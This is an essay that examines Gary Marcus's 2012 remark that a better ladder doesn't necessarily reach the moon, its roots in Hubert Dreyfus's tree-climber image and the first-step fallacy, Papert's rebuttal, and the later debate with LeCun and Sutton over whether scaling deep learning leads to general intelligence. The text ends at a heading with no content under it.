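# Gary Marcus's 2012 remark that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon

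## What Marcus wrote in 2012

In his November 2012 New Yorker article *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". By the ladder he meant deep learning, an AI method that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had helped pioneer and that had just begun to win contests, and by the moon he meant a machine with general intelligence. Researchers now call that goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, though definitions differ. The line resurfaced years later in the argument over whether ever larger models will lead to AGI. Marcus presented it as a paraphrase of an old parable, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already compared the rule-based AI of 1965 to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

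### Learning from examples, and following rules

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data, instead of programming rules by hand. Marcus described the method in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which revisited his 2012 claims. A neural network has input units that stand for things like pixels, output units that stand for possible answers, and hidden layers of units in between. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer feeds it correctly labeled images. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network also gives the right label for most new images.

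Symbol manipulation means computing with explicit symbols and rules, as in logic, algebra or ordinary program code. The equation f = ma gives a force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has ever plugged in, because it relates variables rather than particular numbers. Logic works the same way. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for Nautilus, Marcus gave an example with nonsense words. If plonk implies queegle, and queegle is not true, then plonk is not true. A reader can draw that conclusion without knowing what either word means. Such rules do badly with raw sounds and pixels, and Marcus granted that nobody would use them for speech recognition any more.

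### The autumn of 2012

Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but data and computing power had become more plentiful, and an image recognition contest showed the effect. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters on roughly a million labelled photographs in about a thousand categories, taken from a large collection called ImageNet. The contest allowed each program five guesses per picture. Theirs missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

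Google's best-known network of that year learned without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to encode the frames and reconstruct them. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The team then searched the network for single units that responded to particular things, and found one for cat faces. It classified 74.8% of the test images correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%, because most of the test images contained no cat. The best unit for human faces reached 81.7%. When the team removed the frames with faces from the training data, that figure fell to 72.5%, about the same as a simple filter, so the network had learned to detect faces from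 seeing them.

Le and colleagues trained the network further, this time with labels, to sort ImageNet pictures into some 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system and less than 0.005% for random guessing.

This work reached the front page of The New York Times in John Markoff's report *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012), which went online on 23 November. Markoff wrote that Google's cluster had trained itself to recognise the 20,000 kinds of object, but didn't mention the labels. He also reported that Hinton's students had won a drug-discovery contest that they entered at the last minute, with no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets, and that in Tianjin a Microsoft program had turned a lecture by the company's research chief into spoken Mandarin, sentence by sentence, in a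 simulation of his voice. Markoff warned that AI had a history of misplaced enthusiasm followed by collapse. But he ended with a quote from Hinton, who told him that the approach "scales beautifully" and that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster".

### "Doesn't necessarily"

Marcus's article came out two days later, partly in response to Markoff's. He called deep learning "important work, with immediate practical applications", and he didn't dispute that the networks would improve, but he questioned where that improvement would lead. He wrote that with deep learning, "Hinton has built a better ladder", "but a better ladder doesn't ..." He repeated the sentence in a September 2022 post, *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*

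The popular version, that a ladder won't get you to the moon, is a stronger claim. If deep learning alone one day produced AGI, the popular version would be false, but Marcus's sentence would still be true, because he said only that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you there. His sentence is very hard to refute because he predicted so little. He was saying that deep learning may not be enough, which was a fair thing to tell newspaper readers in 2012 and which many deep learning researchers could have agreed with.

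The word "necessarily" is easily lost, as Marcus's own slides show. In *A very very brief history of AI so far*, a talk from May 2023, he quoted the line correctly and then asked what comes next "if our ever-taller ladders won't get us to the moon". The "if" leaves the question open, but he assumes in the rest of the talk that they won't. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had gone further in 2022 with his own version of the metaphor, saying that the ladder had "no way" of getting there.

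Marcus shouldn't be judged only by the ladder remark, because he also made stronger claims. In the same 2012 article he stated flatly that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". In his 2018 appraisal he argued that other techniques "must" supplement it if the aim is AGI. His later summaries vary in strength. In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, he said his 2022 essay was about why scaling (improving a model with more computation, data and parameters while keeping the basic method) "wouldn't get us to AGI". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that he had long argued the bet on scaling was "unlikely to succeed". "Unlikely", "must" and "doesn't necessarily" are three different positions, so critics and admirers can each quote the one that suits them.

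### The weaknesses he named

The 2012 article is more specific where Marcus listed four things deep learning lacked. He reprinted the list in 2018 "as a measure of progress" and judged that many of the concerns still held. He stated some of the four more strongly than others. He wrote flatly that the techniques "lack ways" of representing causes, but said only that they were "likely to face challenges" with abstract ideas. He said they had "no obvious ways" of performing logical inference and were "a long way" from using abstract knowledge, which allows that they might eventually do so. He didn't say in 2012 what would count as success on any of the four, but the examples in the 2018 paper are concrete enough to turn each into a test.

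Marcus's 2012 example of a causal relation was the link between a disease and its symptoms. In 2018 he added that children's height and vocabulary rise together, although growing taller doesn't teach them words. A system that has learned only the correlation would predict that a growth hormone enlarges a child's vocabulary. We can therefore test a system by asking it about interventions, that is, what happens to one thing if somebody changes the other, in cases where the training data show only that the two go together. If it keeps answering correctly in unfamiliar settings, the claim that it has no way of representing causes becomes hard to defend.

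In 2012 Marcus gave "sibling" and "identical to" as examples of abstract ideas. His 2018 paper adds an invented one, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People who hear that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition like this. A tester can check by inventing a word, defining it once and asking about new families. Today's language models pass that test easily, but it was a reasonable challenge in 2018.

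"Identical to" goes back to experiments that Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, and he showed them only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for instance. The last binary digit of every even number is 0, so the output unit for that digit had never had to switch on, and the networks learned to leave it off. Extra hidden units or layers did not help. "Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" fit the training examples equally well, so one could object that the networks had made no mistake about their data. But that is close to Marcus's point, because people leap to the general rule and he wanted to know what a machine would need in order to do the same.

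Logical inference is the simplest of the four to test. A tester can give a system premises that use invented words, such as plonk and queegle, so that it can't rely on sentences it has already processed. The test is whether the system draws the conclusions that follow and rejects those that don't. Longer chains of premises make it harder. Marcus also pointed to ordinary sentences that require the same care, such as "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary." They contain the same words, but a reader who confuses them will be wrong about who is leaving whom.

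The last weakness concerned knowledge of what objects are, what they are for and how people use them. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected easy questions that few people have ever had to answer, such as whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew in 2018, nobody had tried using deep learning to answer such questions. A fair test needs many new questions, because published ones soon end up in training data.

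Marcus saw a single difficulty behind most of these. Neural networks did well on cases that lay among their training examples and badly on cases outside them, and he had newer evidence for this than his own small networks. Researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the Atari game Breakout, and a program that had mastered the game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. These results show that the systems of 2017 were brittle, but Marcus did not prove that every system that learns this way must be. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but replied that data are never infinite. His case was therefore partly a prediction about how much such systems could learn from an enormous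 but finite supply of data.

The bet drew on his work on the human mind. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that people learn relationships between variables, much as in algebra. Someone who has grasped x = y + 2 can put any number in place of y. He had found signs of this in a 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up syllables and recognised it in new ones. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, written for Communications of the ACM, he later traced one line of argument from his 1990s experiments through the book to the 2018 appraisal. Given this history, the 2012 list consists mostly of things that variables and rules are good for.

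According to Marcus's summary in Nautilus, he also set out in the book to show that one could build the basic operations of symbol manipulation out of neuron-like parts. He objected to the belief that a network could do without these operations, not to networks that implemented them. So if a large network passed all four tests, Marcus could still say that it had come to manipulate symbols internally, and someone would have to examine its workings to settle the matter.

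### A ladder or a screwdriver

Marcus's metaphor is harsher than his position. A ladder is no part of a moon rocket, so if deep learning is a ladder and AGI is the moon, any time spent improving deep learning to reach AGI is wasted, and researchers should work on something else instead.

Marcus never recommended abandoning deep learning. In the 2012 article he observed that the most powerful AI systems of the day used it as "just one element in a very complicated ensemble of techniques". In 2018 he wrote that there was no need to abandon it and called it "one tool among many", comparing it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and wrenches. He wanted neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Deep learning would handle much of perception, and symbols would handle reasoning about abstract knowledge. He added in the Nautilus essay that symbols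 "won't cut it on their own" either.

Some of his phrases do fit the ladder metaphor. He has called deep learning the wrong tool for "cognition writ large", and he ended a later post, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, by complaining that the field was "mostly chasing ladders to the moon". In the 2018 appraisal, he explained his fear that AI research would get stuck in a local minimum, a spot from which every small step looks like a step back although a much better place lies further off. That is an objection to putting nearly all the field's effort into one method, and it is compatible with keeping the method.

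His texts support the milder reading, that deep learning is a useful component but insufficient by itself. The ladder image suggests a dead end, so readers who know only that will take him for a more radical critic than he was. He was no more certain about his own alternative. In the 2025 interview he still proposed joining neural networks to classical AI, and said that it might get researchers "part of the way there".

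## Dreyfus's tree climber and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, made nearly the same comparison 47 years before Marcus, but against the rival of the approach Marcus criticised. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The programs he reviewed mostly worked by symbol manipulation. They played chess, proved theorems, translated Russian and recognised printed letters. In most of these areas, he found dramatic early success on easy tasks and then very little progress.

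### The man in the tree

Dreyfus began with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who announced in 1957 that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics took seriously, and discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then.

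W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus was scornful about the theorem, the *pons asinorum*, which states that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles and which schoolchildren learn early in geometry. He looked up its history and found the "new" proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300. The program's author had also forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, a deadline that had passed by 1965. Simon's deadline passed in 1967, although AI systems were proving famous open conjectures by 2026.

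Dreyfus introduced the tree a few pages later. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of early AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could "claim tangible progress toward ...". His example was a program that answered questions about baseball using a tiny vocabulary. Its admirers had described it as an important initial step toward explaining how people understand language.

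On the next page he asked whether the slowdown meant that AI was like a spacecraft approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, or that it faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. The difference matters to anyone funding the work, because more effort still brings progress in the first case, while in the second progress stops at the top of the tree.

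Dreyfus thought that AI was in the second position. He observed that a chess player first notices something interesting in one part of the board and only then starts counting out moves, while programs could only count out moves. He believed that people relied on three abilities that programs lacked: using information at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. The programs had succeeded at tasks that didn't require these abilities, so researchers could learn little from their success about tasks that did.

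Dreyfus returned to the tree at the end of the paper. The climber is inching up the last branches, and he resents anyone who shakes the trunk and yells "Come down!" Dreyfus thought the climber would do better to climb down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel. In the same passage he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who never turned lead into gold. Physicists eventually did, by working on the nucleus. He therefore left open the possibility that someone could reach the goal. As he wrote, the Apollo programme was already working towards the moon by other means than climbing trees.

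### Bar-Hillel and the first step

The same argument is also called the first-step fallacy, which means treating an early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. The argument owes much to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Bar-Hillel recalled that the first researchers had quickly solved many problems and concluded that a working system was close, but the problems they had solved were the easy ones.

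In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus quoted a more general statement that Bar-Hillel made in a critique of a 1966 meeting. Bar-Hillel complained that people in AI thought that once a computer could do something at all, making it do that well was only a matter of technical skill. He argued that the step from not being able to do something to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from doing it a little to doing it well.

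Dreyfus called Bar-Hillel's criticism "too generous". Bar-Hillel had accused researchers of underestimating how far they still had to go, like a walker one mile into a thousand-mile road. Dreyfus doubted that they were on the road at all. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal, and he thought the AI programs of the 1960s might even be strides in the opposite direction. If Dreyfus is right, time and money can't solve the problem, as they could if researchers had only underestimated the distance.

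Dreyfus used the argument against several schools of AI. In a note to the 1972 book, he called enthusiasm for perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he applied it to Cog, a humanoid robot that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett began working on after Brooks had built simple insect-like machines. According to Dreyfus, Cog met none of its goals, but Dennett told him that it had made progress on all of them, though more slowly than expected.

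In Dreyfus's 2007 paper, the man in the tree is a monkey. Dreyfus wrote that Bar-Hillel had named the fallacy and that "my brother at RAND" had quipped that it was like saying the first monkey up a tree "was making progress towards flight to the moon". He had thanked this brother, Stuart Dreyfus, in the 1965 paper for help and encouragement, but had not credited him with the joke. The image may well be Stuart's, but the evidence is a recollection from more than forty years later. In 2012, a few months before Marcus's article, Dreyfus instead used the image of a hill climber who expects to reach the sky. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, a memorial article about Dreyfus, still quoted the monkey version, citing the 2007 paper.

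### From the tree to the ladder

Marcus's remark closely resembles Dreyfus's tree climber and may come from it. Both men were writing about AI, and both described a climber who mistakes height for progress toward the moon. But Marcus cited only an "old parable", without saying whose, so the link to Dreyfus is inferred from the resemblance. He could also have met the idea elsewhere. Engineers have a saying that you can't get to the moon by climbing successively taller trees, and Marcus's later phrase about "ever-taller ladders" is closer to that than to anything in Dreyfus's paper. The ladder may be Marcus's own addition.

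Dreyfus compared symbol manipulation to climbing a tree to reach the moon. However the comparison reached Marcus, he applied it to neural networks, with a ladder in place of the tree. Marcus wants more of the symbol manipulation that Dreyfus was criticizing.

Dreyfus favoured neural networks up to a point. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, his 1988 paper with his brother, tells the history of AI as a contest between symbolic programs and neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had reasoned that it would be very hard to write down rules for intelligent behaviour and easier to build a network that learned it. After symbolic programs had struggled with common sense for two decades, the brothers judged that events had vindicated Rosenblatt's intuition. But they said only that neural networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

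Dreyfus and Dreyfus worried mainly about generalisation. A network that has learned from examples has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but "the same type" can be defined in more than one way. If the network gives an unexpected answer, they pointed out, one could equally well say that it had been following a different definition all along. Marcus's networks of 1997 did this when they learned from even numbers to copy a number but end it in 0. A designer can rule out the unwanted definitions in advance, but then the intelligence is the designer's, and the network will fail in a context that the designer didn't foresee.

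The Dreyfus brothers and Marcus saw the same weakness in neural networks but proposed different remedies. Marcus would add variables and rules. The brothers thought that a network might need a brain-like architecture, a humanlike body, and human needs and emotions before it would generalise as people do. They also considered it premature to combine networks with symbols, which Marcus has recommended for much of his career, because neither approach had yet accomplished enough.

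In 1965, though, Dreyfus had been closer to Marcus on the division of labour. He suggested that people should find the promising part of a problem and leave the detailed calculation to computers, which manipulate symbols better than people do. He wrote that a chess player with such a machine would be a formidable opponent. Marcus's neurosymbolic proposal also leaves the detailed calculation to symbol manipulation, but it gives much of the work of finding the promising part to a neural network.

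People have applied the comparison to symbols, perceptrons, robots and deep learning. It doesn't show which method is the tree, so each critic has to argue that separately.

### How tall can a ladder get?

A ladder could reach the moon if it kept doubling in length. The comparison sounds conclusive because everyone knows that ordinary ladders are too short. A 10-metre ladder that doubled every year would be 10.24 km long after ten years, which is taller than Everest but less than 0.003% of the 384,400 km to the moon. After 20 years it would still cover less than 3% of the distance. After 25 years it would measure about 335,500 km, and it would pass the moon during the following year. A critic in year 20 would be right that 97% of the distance remained, but wrong to conclude that the ladder couldn't reach the moon.

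Showing that progress is slow isn't enough for the argument either. A ladder that grew by only 10 metres a year would be useless in practice, but it would reach the moon in about 38 million years. To prove that a method can't reach the goal, a critic has to show that it has a ceiling, a height it will not pass however long people work on it.

Something can improve steadily and still never pass a fixed limit. If the 10-metre ladder gains 5 metres in the first year and half the previous year's gain each year after that, it gets longer every year but never reaches 20 metres. Fast growth does not rule out a limit either. A second 10-metre ladder could nearly double in length each year at first, then slow as it approaches 100 km. If it follows a standard S-shaped curve, its length in metres after *t* years is 100,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 2^−*t*).

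| Years | Ladder that keeps doubling | Ladder with a 100 km ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 m | 319 m |
| 10 | 10.2 km | 9.3 km |
| 25 | 335,500 km | just under 100 km |

In year five, measuring the two ladders would hardly help anyone choose between them. An observer would have to know something about how they are built, such as the load at which they buckle. We have that kind of knowledge about trees, the tallest of which stop at a little over 100 metres. For a research method, somebody has to find out what stops the growth, and neither the impressive early results nor the disappointing later ones will settle it.

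### Papert's reply

Dreyfus did suggest what might limit progress in chess, which was the explosion in the number of possible moves. His most determined critic, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert, thought Dreyfus hadn't done the arithmetic. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and often insulting draft memo, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too big for their computers, one could still ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do, and Dreyfus had never done so.

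Papert gave a good example of Dreyfus's carelessness. Dreyfus had said that a checkers program succeeded because one could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven. That makes roughly 80 quadrillion possible sequences of twenty moves, and a computer examining a million of them per second would need about 2,500 years.

The same arithmetic gives Dreyfus some support in chess, where Papert took 30 legal moves as a plausible average. A program that examines every move has to do 30 times as much work to look one move further ahead. A thousand times the computing capacity therefore lets it look about two moves further, and a million times about four, counting each player's moves separately. These gains are small, but more capacity still helps, and programs can look further by skipping unpromising moves. People had to build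 the machines to find out whether a few extra moves would make a champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the boundary that Dreyfus had called "near" was further away in chess than he had suggested.

While one of Dreyfus's later articles was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game beside his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert argued that if the defeat counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed its first test. If it didn't count, Papert wanted to know what kind of development would.

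Papert also thought that Dreyfus misunderstood how a technology develops. Early aviators built whole aircraft and flew them, so an onlooker could judge each one by whether it stayed up. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but the lasting contribution was an aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control, which spectators on the ground could not have seen. Later, a metallurgist could make a fundamental contribution to aviation without being able to build a plane. Papert wrote that when AI researchers moved on to specialised problems of this kind, Dreyfus mistook the change for stagnation. This is a fair warning about judging a field by its demonstrations, though the same argument could defend a field that really had stagnated.

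Papert's most useful idea was to separate four possible barriers to an intelligent machine. A Turing Barrier is absolute, because no finite machine can do the task. A Theory Barrier means that researchers don't yet know how to do it. An Economic Barrier means that they have ideas but can't pay for the programming or the memory. A People Barrier means that too few talented people are available to do the work. Papert argued that Dreyfus had watched a few small, underfunded programs fail and announced a Turing Barrier.

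Dreyfus remarked in 1965 that a little over five years earlier, a machine for reading print was supposed to be imminent and a moon flight was science fiction. By 1965, he said, the moon project was well under way, but no versatile print reader was in sight. Papert replied that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. Print readers also had to compete with human typists on price, and by 1968 several dozen kinds were on the market.

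As Dreyfus had predicted, translation and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns defeated hand-written rules for decades. But he also said that significant progress there would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", and neural networks now do both on digital computers. In Papert's terms, the obstacle was mostly a Theory Barrier, with an Economic Barrier behind it, since the networks needed far more data and computation than anyone had in 1965. Dreyfus had conceded part of this by 1972, when he noted that nobody had ruled out learning by a sufficiently complex neural net.

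Papert did no better on that question. In the memo he mocked the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. A year later he and his colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of Rosenblatt's networks. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the book's proofs covered networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgment" that extending the approach to more layers was sterile. Most of the field took the matter as settled, Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote, and funding for neural networks dried up. The networks that won the contests of 2012 had many layers, and they ran on computers far more than a million times as powerful as those of the 1960s.

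## The ladder in the debate over scaling

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied Dreyfus's argument to deep learning. By then the field's leading example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and companies often train them further to follow instructions and reason. People had called GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence", and they had earlier described the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as first steps. These three systems worked in very different ways, so they can hardly all have been steps along the same path.

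Mitchell called this the first-step fallacy, after Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel, and retold Stuart Dreyfus's joke about the monkey. Machines already outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", but a network can do well on such a test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, so a higher score may have nothing to do with understanding. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thought the obstacle was common sense. But she wrote that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing, and she didn't claim that scaling would fail.

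### Marcus's wall

Marcus was less reserved in March 2022, when he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. A wall is a stronger image than a ladder because it implies that progress will stop. But the essay is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

Marcus's main target was scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to predict how a model's error falls as its size, data or computation grows. He objected that this error is in predicting words, and that predicting words better isn't the same as comprehension. He and Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3's continuation was fluent but nonsensical, with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

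He also pointed out that scaling laws are only observations and might not hold forever. Moore's law, a trend in computer chip production, held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He saw early signs of a slowdown in AI. He cited work from the company DeepMind in which scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper which, by his account, found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

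Marcus's best example for symbol manipulation was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a video game from 1987. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't succeed by memorising the map. A program that used only symbol manipulation beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. The result was an upset, but it came from one game and applied only to the networks of 2021.

His proposed remedy was still a neurosymbolic system, and he illustrated it with spell-checking. By studying how users correct themselves, a program can learn that "teh" should be "the" without spelling rules. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", which presumably no user had ever typed, and Davis took this as a sign that Google combines learning with symbols. Marcus added that much of the world's knowledge is already in symbolic form, so a system that learns everything from scratch wastes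 effort. Engineers can also check symbolic programs more easily than neural networks, whose workings are hard to inspect.

Marcus reviewed the essay two years later and marked almost every claim "still true" or still open. He granted that there had been "obvious and immense progress" and that scaling had "undeniably helped", and he would have softened the title slightly. The review is hard to check, because many of his verdicts depend on words such as "genuinely" and "reliable" and he didn't say what would meet those standards. His claim that driverless cars had seen no commercial rollout can be checked, and it was wrong, because Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

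### LeCun's rocket

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the ladder metaphor in a September 2022 interview that ZDNET headlined *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*. He said that there was "no way this ladder is going to get us there" and that "we need to build rockets". He admitted that he couldn't give the details of how to build one, only the basic principles.

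LeCun told ZDNET that scaling is "necessary, but not sufficient". He said that neural networks get better as they get bigger, and that any system with common sense will be big. His example of the limits of scaling was the driverless car. A team can soon build a car that drives itself for a few minutes without hurting anyone. But when the engineers plot how much it improves each time they double the training data, they realise that more data will never make it safe enough, because too many unusual situations occur on the road. LeCun put the target at less than one fatal accident per 200 million kilometres.

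LeCun was blunter about language models. In an essay that Marcus quoted, he and his co-author Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. The ladder argument depends on such a limit. LeCun's reason is that text leaves out most of what people know. According to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024), he estimated that a person would need around 100,000 years to read what a leading language model trains on, but that a typical four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data. Children therefore take in a great deal that isn't text, but the estimate doesn't establish that a machine needs the same information to become intelligent.

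LeCun's rocket is a system that learns a model of the world and plans with it. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. To plan, the system needs a goal and a cost function, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from that goal. Before acting, the system tries a sequence of actions inside its model, calculates the cost, and adjusts the actions to lower it, repeating these steps until it has a good plan. LeCun told ZDNET that engineers at the start of the space age calculated rocket trajectories in much the same way.

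The hard part is learning the model from video. A program can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible video frame. Most of the detail in a frame is also useless. A driverless car has to predict that a child will run after a ball, but not how each leaf on a roadside tree will move. LeCun therefore proposed a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), in which one network turns each input into a simplified representation and another makes predictions about the representations. If the first network gives the same output for every input during training, prediction becomes trivial and the system learns nothing. LeCun said in 2022 that his team might meet obstacles it couldn't overcome.

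Marcus also wants a model of the world, but his would include explicit rules and stored facts. It might contain the rule that whatever is in a closed box moves with the box, and apply that rule to any box and any contents. LeCun's planner has no such rules and reasons by adjusting numbers until the cost is low. LeCun told ZDNET that he didn't know how to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks, and that his approach might do the same job "without explicit symbol manipulation".

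Marcus and LeCun therefore used "ladder" to mean different things. Marcus meant deep learning itself in 2012, while LeCun meant the methods that most laboratories were scaling up in 2022. LeCun's rocket consists of neural networks trained by back-propagation, so if it reached the moon, deep learning would have got there.

### The dispute over credit

The interview angered Marcus, and in a post the next day he set seven of LeCun's positions beside earlier statements of his own, including their remarks about ladders. He wrote that he wouldn't accuse LeCun of plagiarism, because LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. But LeCun had publicly called Marcus's 2018 appraisal "mostly wrong", so he certainly knew of it, and Marcus thought he should have given credit. LeCun had also told ZDNET that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus sent ZDNET a list of five,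 which it added to the article.

In a later post, written as LeCun was launching a start-up, Marcus accused him of "plagiarism of ideas". He quoted an official American definition that covers taking someone's metaphor without credit. The charge is weak when applied to the ladder, because Marcus had borrowed the image himself. He has a better case about language models. When Marcus criticised them in 2019, LeCun accused him of "fighting a rear-guard battle", but later made many of the same criticisms.

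LeCun has said little in reply. He had told ZDNET that he claimed no priority for most of what was in his paper, but he was answering a different critic. When Marcus suggested on LinkedIn that LeCun had come to accept some of his ideas, LeCun asked "what idea" he meant. Marcus answered with an open letter that listed several and concluded that the two "should be allies".

### What the critics say now

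LeCun has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which works on his alternative. In January 2026 he warned in The New York Times that the industry was heading toward a "dead end" (NYU, 2026). In the conversation with Manyika, he argued that developers can train a language model on the common questions but will never cover all the rare ones, and that a model that seemed smart produces nonsense when asked one of those. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

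Marcus said in spring 2026 that the field was already moving away from scaling without admitting it. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival conversation, he credited most recent progress to what developers call the harness, the ordinary software around a language model, such as loops and a Python interpreter, which he considers symbolic AI. He also made fun of people who extend a curve from a few points, joking that a baby who doubles his weight in his first month would, at that rate, weigh a trillion pounds soon after his third birthday.

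Both critics now limit their claim to pure language models. LeCun says systems that generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". This narrower claim is easier to defend but applies to fewer of the systems people use.

By November 2026 Marcus was also making an economic argument. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he allowed that language models might be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough "to justify the trillions being invested". Papert would have called this an Economic Barrier, and it is a much weaker claim than saying the ladder can't reach the moon.

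### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks human knowledge is the ladder that is too short. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human insight, "and by a large margin". Massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and learning did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

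Sutton saw that, each time, building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but in the long run "it plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Dreyfus had made much the same complaint about symbolic programs. The strongest part of Sutton's case is that he supports it with a record of past results, whereas the ladder image is only an analogy. His examples favour his case, though, because games, speech and vision all give researchers a clear score to improve.

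Sutton and Marcus can both cite DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in support of their views. Sutton recommends search and learning because both improve with more computation, and AlphaGo used both. Marcus counts its search through a tree of moves as symbol manipulation and calls AlphaGo a hybrid. They disagree about whether people should also build their own knowledge of things like objects and space into the machine. Even Sutton's vision example keeps some human design, since he acknowledges that modern networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks, told ZDNET that a system should learn everything but needs "the right architecture" to do so.

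Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who led the Cog project, published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week. That year he also complained, in a remark Mitchell quoted, that the field had stayed in a cul-de-sac because "Moore's law just kept feeding us". On this view, cheap computation makes a dead end harder to notice.

Sutton's lesson doesn't imply that language models will reach AGI. He ended the essay by asking for systems "that can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating human text instead of learning from experience.

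### What ten times the computation buys

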